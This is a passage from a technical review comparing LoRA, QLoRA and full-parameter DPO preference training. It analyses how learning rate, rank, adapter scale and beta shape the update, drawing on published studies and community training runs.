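For ordinary DPO, LoRA and full-parameter training have identical scores on each test. This could be a coincidence, but that is unlikely. Over three runs, the LoRA scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 points on GSM8K and 0.33 on MATH500. If full-parameter training did equally well on average and varied by the same amount, the two methods would match exactly on both tests only about one time in fifty. Someone may have copied the LoRA scores into the full-parameter table by mistake. Until Oi and colleagues clarify this, the row is poor evidence that the methods tie, though it is the most important comparison here.

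With the other three losses, LoRA was ahead on GSM8K by 0.4 to 1.7 points. These differences are larger than the variation between LoRA runs, which was 0.2 points or less. On MATH500, LoRA was ahead with two losses and behind with one. One point on MATH500 is five problems, so none of these differences means much.

The GSM8K lead could easily come from differences in tuning. Oi and colleagues give learning rates for the LoRA runs but not the full-parameter runs. If they used 2e-5 for both, the full-parameter runs had 40 times the rate in the original Zephyr recipe, and their slightly lower scores would be unsurprising. A learning-rate search would have taken little compute, because a DPO run on this data took about 37 minutes on four GPUs.

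Counting correct solutions avoids the problems of a language-model judge, but it doesn't show how adapter and full-parameter DPO compare on conversation. Oi and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B chat model with DPO, raising its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 40.3%, but they reported only one version of that run, so it doesn't compare the two methods.

### Does a higher rank help?

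If an adapter falls short of full-parameter DPO because its rank is too low, raising the rank should improve the results. Oi and colleagues varied rank and β separately on Llama-3-8B and got these scores on GSM8K.

| | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.53 | 64.37 | 63.84 |
| ADPO | 65.81 | 68.08 | 68.23 |

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.47 | 64.37 | 63.91 |
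| ADPO | 68.61 | 68.08 | 64.90 |

Under ordinary DPO, a 16-fold increase in rank changed the score by less than one point, and the middle rank scored highest. A threefold change in β moved the score by nearly two points. ADPO improved by 2.3 points between ranks 4 and 16 and hardly at all after that. An adapter large enough for one loss can therefore be too small for another on the same data, perhaps because ADPO gives the model feedback on every segment instead of one signal per answer.

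*LoRTA* (2024) also reports that larger ranks did not improve preference training. The experiments used Llama 2 7B, the Orca DPO Pairs dataset and β = 0.1. A rank-1 LoRA adapter with 524,000 parameters reached a held-out loss of 0.44, down from 0.693 at the start, and an MT-Bench score of 4.08. LoRTA, a more compact adapter that represents the updates as a low-rank tensor, did about as well with 4,000 parameters. Because so few parameters can hardly encode much new behaviour, the preferred and rejected answers in this dataset probably differ in some simple way that a tiny change to the model can pick up.

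These results make it less likely that rank is the main limit on ordinary DPO with short answers. They don't rule out a gap between adapter and full-parameter DPO, because neither study tested rank alongside a full-parameter run that was clearly separate and well tuned.

### LoRA against QLoRA in DPO

The best evidence on 4-bit weights is older. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues ran more than 300 experiments on four 7B models: LLaMA-1, Mistral 7B, and an instruction-tuned version of each. They varied the preference data, compared SFT with DPO, and found that DPO worked best on the instruction-tuned models. They contrast several of their findings with earlier work on full-parameter training, but they trained only adapters, so the adapters may or may not explain the differences.

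But they did run DPO with both LoRA and QLoRA. The table shows results for the two instruction-tuned models, which were trained on BeaverTails preference pairs that favor either harmless or helpful answers. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against GPT-4. The harmlessness score comes from a toxicity classifier, and higher is better. Each cell lists the QLoRA result first.

| Model and preference | AlpacaEval | Harmlessness | MMLU |
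|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, harmless | 13.0 / 13.7 | 3.52 / 5.12 | 52.9 / 52.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, helpful | 15.3 / 19.0 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 53.5 / 52.9 |
| Vicuna 7B, harmless | 10.0 / 13.3 | 4.71 / 5.37 | 46.8 / 45.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, helpful | 11.9 / 20.4 | 2.51 / 3.23 | 46.5 / 45.3 |
| Average | 12.6 / 16.6 | 3.23 / 3.98 | 49.9 / 49.0 |

Thakkar and colleagues conclude that LoRA and QLoRA perform similarly. This is fair for MMLU, but LoRA scored 4 points higher on AlpacaEval, about a third above QLoRA's score. When the base models are included, LoRA was ahead on AlpacaEval in seven of eight cases, by 2.5 points on average, and never ahead on MMLU. A comparison on MMLU alone would have missed this difference, as it would have missed the one between QLoRA and full fine-tuning in Tülu 2.

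LoRA may simply have moved further from the starting model than QLoRA did. That would explain all three columns of the table, since LoRA scored higher on what the preference data rewarded and lost slightly more general knowledge. In that case, QLoRA might have matched LoRA with a higher learning rate or more steps. Thakkar and colleagues did not report KL, so we can't check this. Another possibility is that rounding the weights to 4 bits damaged the models' writing before DPO began. AlpacaEval scores for the models before DPO, in both precisions, would have settled this, but the paper doesn't include them.

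Thakkar and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds but published no measure of spread. Of the 16 AlpacaEval scores for DPO on BeaverTails, 15 equal a whole number of wins out of 802 to 805 questions. For example, 19.006% is 153 out of 805. An average over five runs would rarely equal a whole number of wins, so each score probably comes from a single run. The 8.5-point difference on Vicuna with helpful data may be partly due to chance.

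Both methods used a learning rate of 5e-5, ten times the rate in Hugging Face's QLoRA recipe, and the hyperparameter search covered only rank and alpha. Some training runs on the base Mistral model went badly wrong. When it was trained on helpful pairs, its harmlessness score fell from 1.26 to −9.4 with both LoRA and QLoRA, so 4-bit weights did not cause that drop. This evidence makes a QLoRA penalty in open-ended writing plausible, but the comparison needs to be repeated on a current model with a lower learning rate.

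### Adapter runs with nothing to compare them with

Many projects run DPO only with an adapter, which makes a disappointing result hard to explain. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a family of open chat models trained with full-parameter SFT and then a rank-32 LoRA adapter for DPO. The developers chose LoRA to avoid holding a separate reference model in memory. On the 8B model, DPO raised MT-Bench from 8.18 to 8.27 and TruthfulQA from 56.4 to 58.7, but lowered Big-Bench from 44.6 to 43.0. On the larger models, DPO made so little difference that the developers released the SFT versions.

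The adapter may have been too restrictive, the learning rate of 3e-6 may have been too low, or SFT may have left little for DPO to improve. A single full-parameter run on the 8B model would have helped distinguish these explanations. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026), a study of mental-health text classification, also uses DPO only with LoRA and QLoRA.

A well-funded lab could run a proper test at 8B. DPO for the 8B Tülu 3 model took 80 GPU-hours, so trying four learning rates and repeating the best one with two more seeds would take about 480 GPU-hours for the full-parameter half of the comparison.

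### The comparisons side by side

In the table, a positive gap means that the adapter scored higher than full-parameter training. The last row compares QLoRA with LoRA instead.

| Study | Model and test | Gap | What a fair test would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues, LoRA at 5e-6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, planted preference for names | −0.012 and −0.004 in probability; +0.04 in reward-model score | More LoRA seeds; a learning-rate search for full-parameter DPO |
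| Ferrara and colleagues, LoRA at 2e-5 | The same | +0.032 and +0.006 in probability; +0.29 in reward-model score | The same |
| Feng and Yang | GPT-2, matching questions | −1.57 points, after −2.17 before DPO | A shared SFT model; a reference model in the loss; a learning-rate search for LoRA; more seeds; written answers |
| Oi and colleagues, ordinary DPO | Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0 on both tests, possibly through a copying error | Confirmation of the scores; a learning-rate search for each method; judged chat answers |
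| Oi and colleagues, three other losses | The same | +0.4 to +1.7 points on GSM8K; −1.2 to +1.0 on MATH500 | A learning-rate search for each method; judged chat answers |
| Thakkar and colleagues, QLoRA minus LoRA | Four 7B models, BeaverTails pairs | −2.5 points on AlpacaEval; +0.7 on MMLU | A full-parameter run; a learning-rate search for each method; the spread between seeds; KL |

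## How do learning rate, rank and adapter scale set the size of the update?

The comparisons so far used many combinations of learning rate, rank and alpha. These settings determine how far each training step moves the model's weights, so a change in one can look like an effect of another. With the Adam optimizer and the usual α/r scale, the first step of a LoRA run depends on alpha times the learning rate and hardly on the rank. Raising the rank while holding α/r constant therefore makes the steps larger, because alpha rises too.

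### The first two Adam steps

Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. As Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) write it in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, the update is

change = −η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m̂ and v̂ are the two averages, corrected for having started at zero, and ε is a tiny constant. At the first step, m̂ is the gradient g and v̂ is g², so the change is −η · g/|g| if we ignore ε. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by η, however large or small the gradient is. Constant factors in the gradient, such as α/r or β, cancel.

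As shown earlier, only B changes at the first step of a new adapter, and its gradient is (α/r) · G Aᵀ. Each entry of B therefore moves from 0 to either +η or −η. The adapted matrix then changes by

ΔW = −(α/r) · η · sign(G Aᵀ) · A

The scale α/r cancelled in the step that B took, but it returns here because the forward pass multiplies BA by it.

For example, take a matrix in Mistral 7B with 4,096 inputs and an adapter with r = 16 and α = 16. Hugging Face's adapter library draws the entries of A uniformly from about −0.016 to 0.016, so their typical size is 0.009. After the first step at η = 5e-6, each entry of ΔW is the sum of 16 products, each ±5e-6 times an entry of A. The signs are mostly random, so the sum is typically about four times as large as one product, or 1.8e-7. The first step of full-parameter training at η = 5e-7 moves each weight by 5e-7, so the adapter moves a typical weight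 only about a third as far, even with ten times the learning rate.

At the second step B is nonzero, so A gets a gradient. This gradient is very small, but Adam rescales it, so with the usual settings each entry of A moves by about 0.74η unless the gradient is small enough for ε to matter. The movement has little effect at first because the forward pass multiplies it by B, which is still small.

In a short DPO run, the adapter matrix A may change little. The official Zephyr QLoRA run made about 960 updates, at a learning rate that averaged about half its peak of 5e-6. An entry of A that moved in the same direction at every step would change by about 0.0024, roughly a quarter of its typical starting size. Adapter DPO at these rates therefore mostly trains B, while the random A stays nearly fixed. This may do no harm, since *LoRTA* mentions LoRA-FA, an adapter design that freezes A at its random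 starting values and performs about as well as LoRA.

### Raising the rank from 16 to 128

To estimate how much the first step lowers the loss, we can multiply each entry's gradient by its movement and add up the results:

predicted fall in loss = η · (α/r) · (sum of the absolute entries of G Aᵀ)

The matrix G Aᵀ has r columns, so it has eight times as many entries at rank 128 as at rank 16, and their typical size is the same. If α stays at 16, the scale falls from 1 to 0.125, which cancels the effect of the extra entries, and the first step has the same expected reduction in loss at both ranks. If α rises with the rank to keep the scale at 1, the first step at rank 128 lowers the loss eight times as much, as if the learning rate had been raised from 5e-6 to 4e-5.

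*A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023) proposes a third rule, rsLoRA, which divides α by √r instead of r. The last two columns show the first step at rank 128 relative to rank 16.

| Rule | Scale at rank 16 | Scale at rank 128 | Predicted fall in loss | Typical change in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α/r with α fixed at 16 | 1 | 0.125 | same | 0.35 times |
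| α/r with α equal to r | 1 | 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| rsLoRA, α/√r with α fixed at 16 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.8 times | same |

Kalajdzievski proved that, as the rank grows without limit, only a scale proportional to 1/√r keeps the adapter's outputs and gradients from exploding or shrinking towards zero. The reason is easiest to see with plain gradient descent, where the update to B is proportional to the scale and the forward pass multiplies by the scale again. The effect of the first step is therefore proportional to the scale squared times r. A scale of α/r makes this α²/r, which shrinks as the rank rises, while α/√r makes it α², which doesn't depend on rank. Adam cancels one of the two scale factors, so under Adam the α/r rule instead keeps the initial fall in loss the same across ranks.

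Kalajdzievski also tested the rule by training Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048, using AdamW at a learning rate of 5e-5. With α/r, all ranks ended at about the same loss. With α/√r, higher ranks did better, but they also took larger steps. To check that rsLoRA was doing more than raising the learning rate, Kalajdzievski tried a range of learning rates for ordinary LoRA at rank 4, and none matched high-rank rsLoRA. This is good evidence that rank 4 was too small for the data, but it doesn't show that α/r holds back high ranks. Testing that would also require tuning the learning rate for high-rank LoRA with α/r.

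The best learning rate for a whole run can depend on rank differently than the first-step calculation suggests. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives that the best rate doesn't depend on rank when the scale is proportional to 1/r, but falls as 1/√r when the scale is constant. Going from rank 16 to 128 at a constant scale would then require dividing the learning rate by 2.8, rather than the 8 suggested by the first-step calculation. The two probably differ because A and B both move a long way in a long run, so the change in the weights grows roughly with η². The paper's tests were on SFT. For a short DPO run in which A barely moves, the right divisor is probably closer to 8.

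Switching an existing recipe to rsLoRA at rank 128 with α = 16 raises the adapter scale from 0.125 to 1.41. This makes the first step 11 times as large unless the user also lowers α or the learning rate.

### Why adapters use about ten times the learning rate

The tenfold rule is mainly an empirical finding. The broadest evidence for it is *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 blog post by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab. They tried a range of learning rates with LoRA and full-parameter training on 14 Llama and Qwen models, using the Tülu 3 SFT data, and fitted a formula for the best rate. The best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times that for full-parameter training, regardless of the model's width. Their preliminary evidence suggests about 15 times for runs shorter than roughly 100 steps. This makes sense because B starts at zero, so the same learning rate has less effect early in training.

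The first-step calculation explains why the adapter's learning rate should be higher, because a change in B reaches the model's weights only after being multiplied by the small entries of A. It doesn't explain why the measured ratio is ten. Schulman and the lab tried to derive the ratio and got the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32. They acknowledge that they have no adequate theory for the measured value.

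*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks* also predicts that the ratio of the best LoRA rate to the best full-parameter rate depends on width. In its theory, the best full-parameter rate is inversely proportional to width, while the best rate for standard LoRA with a 1/r scale is inversely proportional to the square root of width. Quadrupling the width should then double the ratio, but Thinking Machines Lab did not find this. The theory also suggests that starting B at random values and A at zero, with a constant scale of 1, could avoid the need to convert between the two rates. The best LoRA rate should then change with width as it does in full-parameter training, so the full-parameter rate might carry over directly. An adapter that starts this way would also pass the ln 2 check, because BA is still zero.

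*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) attributes LoRA's high learning rate to an alpha that is too small. In SFT on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, LoRA with an alpha of 16 needed about ten times the full-parameter rate. As alpha rose, the best learning rate fell and the best held-out loss improved. At the full-parameter rate of 2e-5, the best alpha was at least 256 in all four of the paper's model and dataset combinations, and it grew roughly with the square root of the rank.

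By contrast, Thinking Machines Lab could not improve on α = 32. Its post shows how raising α could differ from raising the learning rate. With Adam, only two combinations of settings affect training. The first, α times the initial size of A times the learning rate for B, sets the size of the first updates. The second, the initial size of A divided by A's learning rate, sets how many steps it takes to change A substantially. Raising α while lowering the learning rate can leave the first combination unchanged, but it makes A change more slowly.

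*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor* argues that changing A and B more slowly is better because each update includes an unwanted term, the change in B times the change in A, which need not lower the loss. This term grows with the square of the learning rate, whereas the useful part grows in proportion to the learning rate. The unwanted term should hardly matter at DPO learning rates, because a typical entry of A is about 1,800 times as large as a step of 5e-6, compared with 45 times for the 2e-4 common in SFT. In a short DPO run, doubling alpha should therefore have almost the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

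So a learning-rate ratio means little without alpha. Ferrara and colleagues matched full-parameter DPO using LoRA with ten times the learning rate and α = 64. By the first-step calculation, this is equivalent to using α = 32 with 20 times the full-parameter learning rate.

Variants of LoRA also need tuning. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants reported results at a single fixed learning rate. When they tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants on SFT tasks, the best scores were within 1–2% of one another. In one of these tests, the best rate for PiSSA, which starts A and B from the main components of the original weights, was a tenth of LoRA's, so a comparison at the same rate would have reflected the choice of rate more than the difference between the methods.

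### What else *LoRA Without Regret* found

Schulman and the lab tested SFT and policy-gradient reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem and training reinforces the correct ones. They didn't test DPO, but their findings are useful for designing DPO experiments because they tuned the learning rate separately for each set-up and varied the rank from 1 to 512.

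With α fixed at 32 and the adapter scaled by α/r, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. As the first-step calculation predicts, the learning curves for different ranks were very close at the start of training, so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

Later in SFT, high-rank LoRA still kept pace with full-parameter training, but lower ranks fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank. The post's explanation is that the adapter ran out of capacity. Qu and colleagues found a similar gap even after tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on 100,000 programming examples with three seeds, and full-parameter training solved 35.6% of problems on HumanEval, a programming test, against 27.9% for rank-8 LoRA. On school mathematics the scores were 61.7% and 59.6%, and on commonsense questions they were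 almost equal. The low rank could explain the programming result, though full-parameter training may also have had another advantage.

In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 matched full-parameter training. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the post with TRL, reports that a rank-1 adapter for SmolLM3, with α = 32 and a learning rate of 1e-5, produced about the same reward curve over 500 steps as full-parameter training at 1e-6. The guide recommends rank 256 for SFT and ranks from 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning, but makes no recommendation for DPO.

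The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered more than the number of parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices alone (250 million parameters) did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices (240 million). Adapting the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward matrices brought no further benefit. Open DPO recipes that adapt every linear layer already include the feed-forward matrices.

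On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full-parameter training as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training. Based on this result, Hugging Face's guide recommends batch sizes below 32, although the original post sets no such limit. The Zephyr QLoRA runs can't show whether the effect applies to DPO, because the runs with smaller batches also made more updates.

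### Does a one-bit label need only a small rank?

Thinking Machines Lab had expected small ranks to work in reinforcement learning, because in a policy-gradient method the only new information from each answer is its reward. A reward that only marks the answer right or wrong carries at most one bit. The lab's mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, and earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits.

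In DPO, if the prompt and both answers are already known, a preference label adds at most one bit of information because it only selects between two possible gradients. Swapping the label reverses the direction of the pair's gradient and changes its weight. UltraFeedback's 64,000 labels therefore contain at most 64,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, while a rank-1 adapter on every linear layer of Mistral 7B has 2.6 million parameters, about 41 per label. Noise reduces the useful information further. If a judge agrees with the true preference 75% of the time and both outcomes are equally likely, each label carries only 0.19 bits about that preference.

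This estimate counts only the labels, but DPO can also learn from the text of the answers. In policy-gradient training, the model generates the answers itself, so they contain little new information, whereas UltraFeedback's answers came from other models. The reference log-probabilities in the Zephyr QLoRA run average about −250 nats per answer, or 720 bits per pair, so memorising all the text could take up to 46 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter could store about 5 million bits and a rank-16 adapter about 84 million. DPO doesn't require the model to memorise every answer, so the amount it needs to learn lies between the label-only estimate and the estimate for all the text.

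Counting labels alone can be misleading. In the Olmo 3 data, the larger of two Qwen3 models always wrote the preferred answer, so the label adds no information once we know which model wrote each answer. Whatever the model learned from DPO must have come from the differences between the texts.

An adapter can have enough parameters and still be unable to make the right change, because its rank restricts the directions in which it can change each matrix. The 2-bit figure also comes from long training on synthetic facts. The one-bit argument makes it plausible that a small rank is enough when most pairs differ in the same simple way, as when a judge consistently prefers more detailed answers. It doesn't establish this for DPO in general, and Schulman and the lab warn that their estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

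### What DPO experiments say about rank

There is little direct evidence, but it points the same way. Oi and colleagues found less than a point of difference between ranks 4 and 64 with ordinary DPO. *LoRTA* found that larger ranks did not help in its own tensor adapter, which shares parameters across layers and attention heads. This doesn't show that raising the rank of an ordinary LoRA adapter would make no difference.

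Those runs used a learning rate of 5e-5, α = 16, 16 pairs per update and one epoch. The held-out loss went up and down as the rank increased, and the paper suggests that more tuning might stabilise it. At rank 2 the tensor adapter had a higher loss than LoRA but a better MT-Bench score, so which adapter did better depended on the measure. The rank-1 LoRA adapter in the comparison was the size of an adapter on the query and value matrices alone, which is a poor placement according to Thinking Machines Lab's results.

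*LoRTA* also shows that a small adapter can solve a task even when a larger adapter's solution can't be compressed well. The researchers tried to compress each weight change in a rank-8 LoRA adapter trained with DPO into a tensor form with shared parameters. The average relative error was 0.83, too high for the compressed adapter to work, although a tensor adapter trained from the start had worked about as well as LoRA. Several quite different weight changes must therefore fit these preferences, and the one LoRA finds isn't necessarily the most compact.

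A comparison of ranks in DPO should either keep alpha fixed under α/r scaling or tune the learning rate for each rank. If alpha rises with rank, a higher-rank run may do better only because its weights change more in the same number of steps.

### Community runs that barely moved or broke down

LaoRay and SeniorKabanocci each uploaded a LoRA run called *zephyr-7b-dpo-lora* to Hugging Face, and the two runs show how far apart results can be. Nobody has reviewed them, and they differ in too many ways to be a controlled test. Both model cards name the handbook's full-parameter SFT model as the starting point, but neither lists the rank or alpha. Comparing changes in reward with changes in log-probability gives β = 0.01 for both.

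| Run | Learning rate | Updates | Epochs | Preferred (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, SeniorKabanocci | 5e-7 | 3,800 | 1 | −27 | −60 | 70% |
| LoRA, LaoRay | 5e-6 | 1,240 | 20 | −1,703 | −1,985 | 65% |
| Handbook, full-parameter | 5e-7 | 480 | 1 | −105 | −205 | 75% |
| Handbook, QLoRA | 5e-6 | 960 | 1 | −86 | −153 | 74% |

SeniorKabanocci's run used the learning rate of the full-parameter recipe. It made eight times as many updates as the handbook's full-parameter run but reached a margin of only 33 nats, compared with 100. We would expect this from an adapter whose learning rate is too low. Its log also flattens over the last third of the run, but the falling learning rate can explain that, as in the handbook runs.

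LaoRay's run had the opposite result, with preferred answers becoming 1,703 nats less likely. On a 300-token answer, that would make each token about 300 times less probable on average. The learning rate was ten times as high as in the other run, but that alone does not seem to explain the drop. The three QLoRA runs by Hugging Face staff described earlier used the same rate and the same β as LaoRay's, and their preferred answers fell by only 86 to 123 nats.

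The more likely cause is repetition. Each epoch had 62 updates of 16 pairs, so the run went through the same 1,000 or so pairs 20 times. The log-probabilities barely changed in the first two epochs, while the learning rate was still warming up. The log-probability of the preferred answers had fallen by 53 nats after the third epoch and by 705 after the sixth. The held-out loss was lowest after the fourth epoch, at 0.613, and ended at 1.562, more than twice its value before training. By then the training loss was close to zero, and the adapter had memorised its pairs but kept making both answers less likely.

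In a third case, a user followed the handbook's QLoRA recipe on a single GPU and reported that the MT-Bench score fell from 6.37 for the SFT model to 1.88 after DPO. The user's only intended change was to cut the batch on each GPU from four pairs to one to save memory, and the user asked whether this could have caused the drop.

The official run used eight GPUs with four pairs each. Switching to one GPU with one pair leaves 2 pairs per update instead of 64, unless the user accumulates gradients over more batches. An epoch then has about 30,000 updates instead of 960. Adam doesn't take smaller steps when the batch is smaller, so at the same learning rate each entry of A and B could move up to 32 times as far, about 0.077. That is more than eight times the typical starting size of A's entries. Much of this movement would be noise that partly cancels, but the run would still be far less stable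 than the official one.

A loading error could also produce a score this low. If the evaluation applied the DPO adapter to the raw Mistral model instead of the SFT model, the answers could be poor even if training had gone well. Evaluating the same loaded model with the DPO adapter switched off would separate the two explanations. If the score returned to about 6.37, the problem would be in the adapter, and the next step would be to repeat the run with enough gradient accumulation to restore 64 pairs per update.

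## What does beta control when rank and learning rate also limit the update?

Beta sets how far from the reference model a DPO run would settle if it trained for long enough. The learning rate, the number of updates and the adapter scale determine how much of that distance the run covers. If the run ends well short of that distance, changing beta has little effect. Adapter runs are often short and take small steps, so lowering beta tenfold can produce almost the same model.

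### Beta at the optimum

At the ideal DPO solution, the margin between two answers equals their reward difference divided by β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference depends on the probability p that a judge prefers the first answer, so

m = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p))

If p is 0.75, the margin is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. If p is 0.9, the margin is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01.

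A preference dataset usually has only one label per pair, however, which isn't enough to determine p. If a policy could fit every pair separately, training would increase its margins without limit at any beta, as if each label were certain. Liu and colleagues mention IPO, a variant of DPO that addresses this tendency to overfit despite the KL constraint. In a real model the pairs share weights, so an update that widens the margin on one pair can narrow it on another. A finite optimum exists only where these effects balance.

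A low-rank adapter may have to apply the same change to more prompts. Suppose it can make answers longer or shorter but can't learn which prompts call for detail, and judges preferred the longer answer in 75% of pairs. At β = 0.1, its best solution favours the longer answer by 11 nats more than the reference does on every prompt. Full-parameter training might learn which prompts call for shorter answers and reach wider margins on both kinds of prompt. The adapter would then stay closer to the reference at the same β because it can't represent the better solution.

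Rank restricts which distinctions the policy can learn, and beta sets how large a difference in probability each distinction should make, so a lower beta doesn't by itself require a higher rank. While the update BA is small, multiplying it by ten multiplies the log-ratios by about ten and leaves the rank unchanged.

### Why beta matters little at first

Before training, each pair's weight in the gradient is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 0.01. With plain gradient descent, the lower-beta run would therefore start ten times more slowly, although people think of a low beta as more aggressive. Adam cancels this factor of ten, so the two runs take almost the same first steps.

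Adam's constant ε is an exception if gradients are extremely small, but a gradient of norm 1 spread evenly over a rank-16 adapter's 42 million parameters is about 1.5e-4 per parameter, or 15,000 times the usual ε of 1e-8. Another exception is gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit and affects more steps at a high beta. Clipping some batches and not others changes their relative influence. Beta also matters from the start if the loss has another term, such as ordinary SFT on the preferred answers, because beta changes the balance between that term and the DPO term.

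Adam cancels out gradient scaling only when the scale factor is constant. Its average of squared gradients typically covers about the last 1,000 steps, which is more than the handbook's whole QLoRA run. If the pair weights fall during the run, the average still includes the larger early gradients, so the updates get smaller.

Raising beta increases the pair weight, β · σ(−βm), until the reward margin βm reaches about 1.28, and decreases it after that. The threshold is m = 12.8 nats at β = 0.1 and m = 128 nats at β = 0.01. Below it, a slightly higher beta strengthens the raw gradient from a pair.

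### When beta starts to limit training

The factor σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin m grows. This table shows the margin, in nats, at which the factor reaches three lower values.

| σ(−βm) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 | 22 | 110 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 44 | 220 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 92 | 460 |

At their average held-out margins, the factor is 0.34 for the handbook's QLoRA model, 0.27 for its full-parameter model and 0.02 for Zephyr-7B-beta. The two handbook runs ended with more than half of their initial pair weight, so by this measure beta was limiting the update only for Zephyr-7B-beta.

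Individual pairs vary widely around these averages. About 22% of Zephyr-7B-beta's held-out pairs were in the wrong order by roughly 34 nats, and σ(−βm) for such a pair is 0.97. The average of this factor over all held-out pairs was therefore at least 0.2, ten times its value at the average margin. But the gradient comes from the training pairs, and their loss limits how large the average factor can be. For one pair, σ(−βm) equals 1 − e^(−loss), and the average over many pairs can't exceed this formula evaluated at the average loss. Zephyr-7B-beta's final training loss was about 0.005, so the average factor over its training pairs was at most a hundredth of its initial value.

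The handbook runs are less clear-cut, where the same formula applied to held-out loss gives upper limits on the average factor of 0.42 for QLoRA and 0.40 for full-parameter training. If the model can't tell a group of pairs apart and their labels agree 75% of the time, the factor at the optimum is 0.25 for pairs with the majority label and 0.75 for the rest. The updates from the two sets cancel and training stops, although the average factor is still 0.375. Noisy labels can therefore bring a run to its limit while the factor is still large, so these averages can't rule out that beta had begun to limit the handbook runs too.

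How fast a run gains margin gives a rough idea of when beta will matter. The handbook's QLoRA run gained 48 nats of margin in its first 400 updates, or 0.12 nats per update. At that rate it would pass 22 nats after about 180 updates and 220 nats after about 1,800, nearly twice the length of the run. Raising its beta from 0.01 to 0.1 should have reduced the final margin of 66 nats considerably. Lowering it to 0.001 should have changed the margin much less, because σ(−βm) at 66 nats would have been 0.48 instead of 0.34. No published run tests either prediction.

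### Identical logs, different drift

For a short adapter run, the relation between beta and the size of the update can be made more exact. As explained earlier, A barely changes at typical DPO learning rates. If the update is also small enough for log-probabilities to respond in proportion to it, then

m ≈ (α/r) · L(B)

loss ≈ −log σ(β · (α/r) · L(B))

where L(B) is a linear function of B that depends on the pair. The loss depends on beta and the adapter scale only through their product. If a user halves beta and doubles alpha, B follows the same path, and every logged loss, reward and accuracy stays the same. But the margin in nats is twice as large, and so is every log-ratio.

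With Adam, halving beta while doubling the learning rate leaves the reward margins nearly unchanged, because the LoRA matrix B moves twice as far but beta is half as large.

For a given rank and number of updates, the product of beta, learning rate and α/r approximately determines the logged curves, while drift in nats also depends on beta separately. Two runs can therefore have indistinguishable reward curves even though one has moved ten times as far from the reference. Comparing their drift requires dividing the rewards by beta first. The approximation should fail for large updates, because a network's outputs do not keep changing in proportion to its weights.

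### Four combinations of beta and update size

A convenient measure of update size is the margin a run would reach if the pair weights never fell. The table shows what to expect when that margin is very small or very large. The drift estimates are for log-ratios on the dataset's pairs.

| | Small update, about 5 nats | Large update, 500 nats or more |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | Weak alignment and very little drift. This is reasoning; no experiment covers it. | Strong alignment with margins of tens of nats and moderate drift. Zephyr-7B-beta fits, at 38 nats, but training updated all its weights. |
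| β = 0.01 | Nearly the same as at β = 0.1, since Adam cancels most of the difference. This too is reasoning. | Strong alignment at first, then margins of hundreds of nats, high drift and a risk of breakdown. LaoRay's adapter run fits, though it also repeated its data 20 times. |

Between these extremes are runs like the handbook's QLoRA run, where β = 0.1 would bind and β = 0.01 mostly does not.

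Some published recipes combine a low beta with a learning rate so small that beta can hardly matter. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a rank-16 adapter trained with α = 16, β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5e-7 for two epochs on 8,000 pairs. SeniorKabanocci's adapter, with the same beta and learning rate, took 3,800 updates to reach a margin of 33 nats. At a batch size of 16, the agent recipe would make only 1,000 updates. The learning rate therefore probably kept the model close to the reference, even though a β of 0.01 only weakly penalizes moving away from it.

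### Beta crossed with rank in agent training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the best direct test of beta and rank together. The study tested whether an agent that has learned to act safely stays safe when further training makes it more helpful. It used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks such as changing a patient's medication dose. One language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness.

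Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA on every linear layer. The experiment tested each model with every combination of two betas (0.05 and 0.1), two ranks (16 and 64), two judges, three seeds and five training plans, such as safety alone or safety followed by helpfulness. Across the four models, this gave 480 combinations, which took about 20 GPU-hours each.

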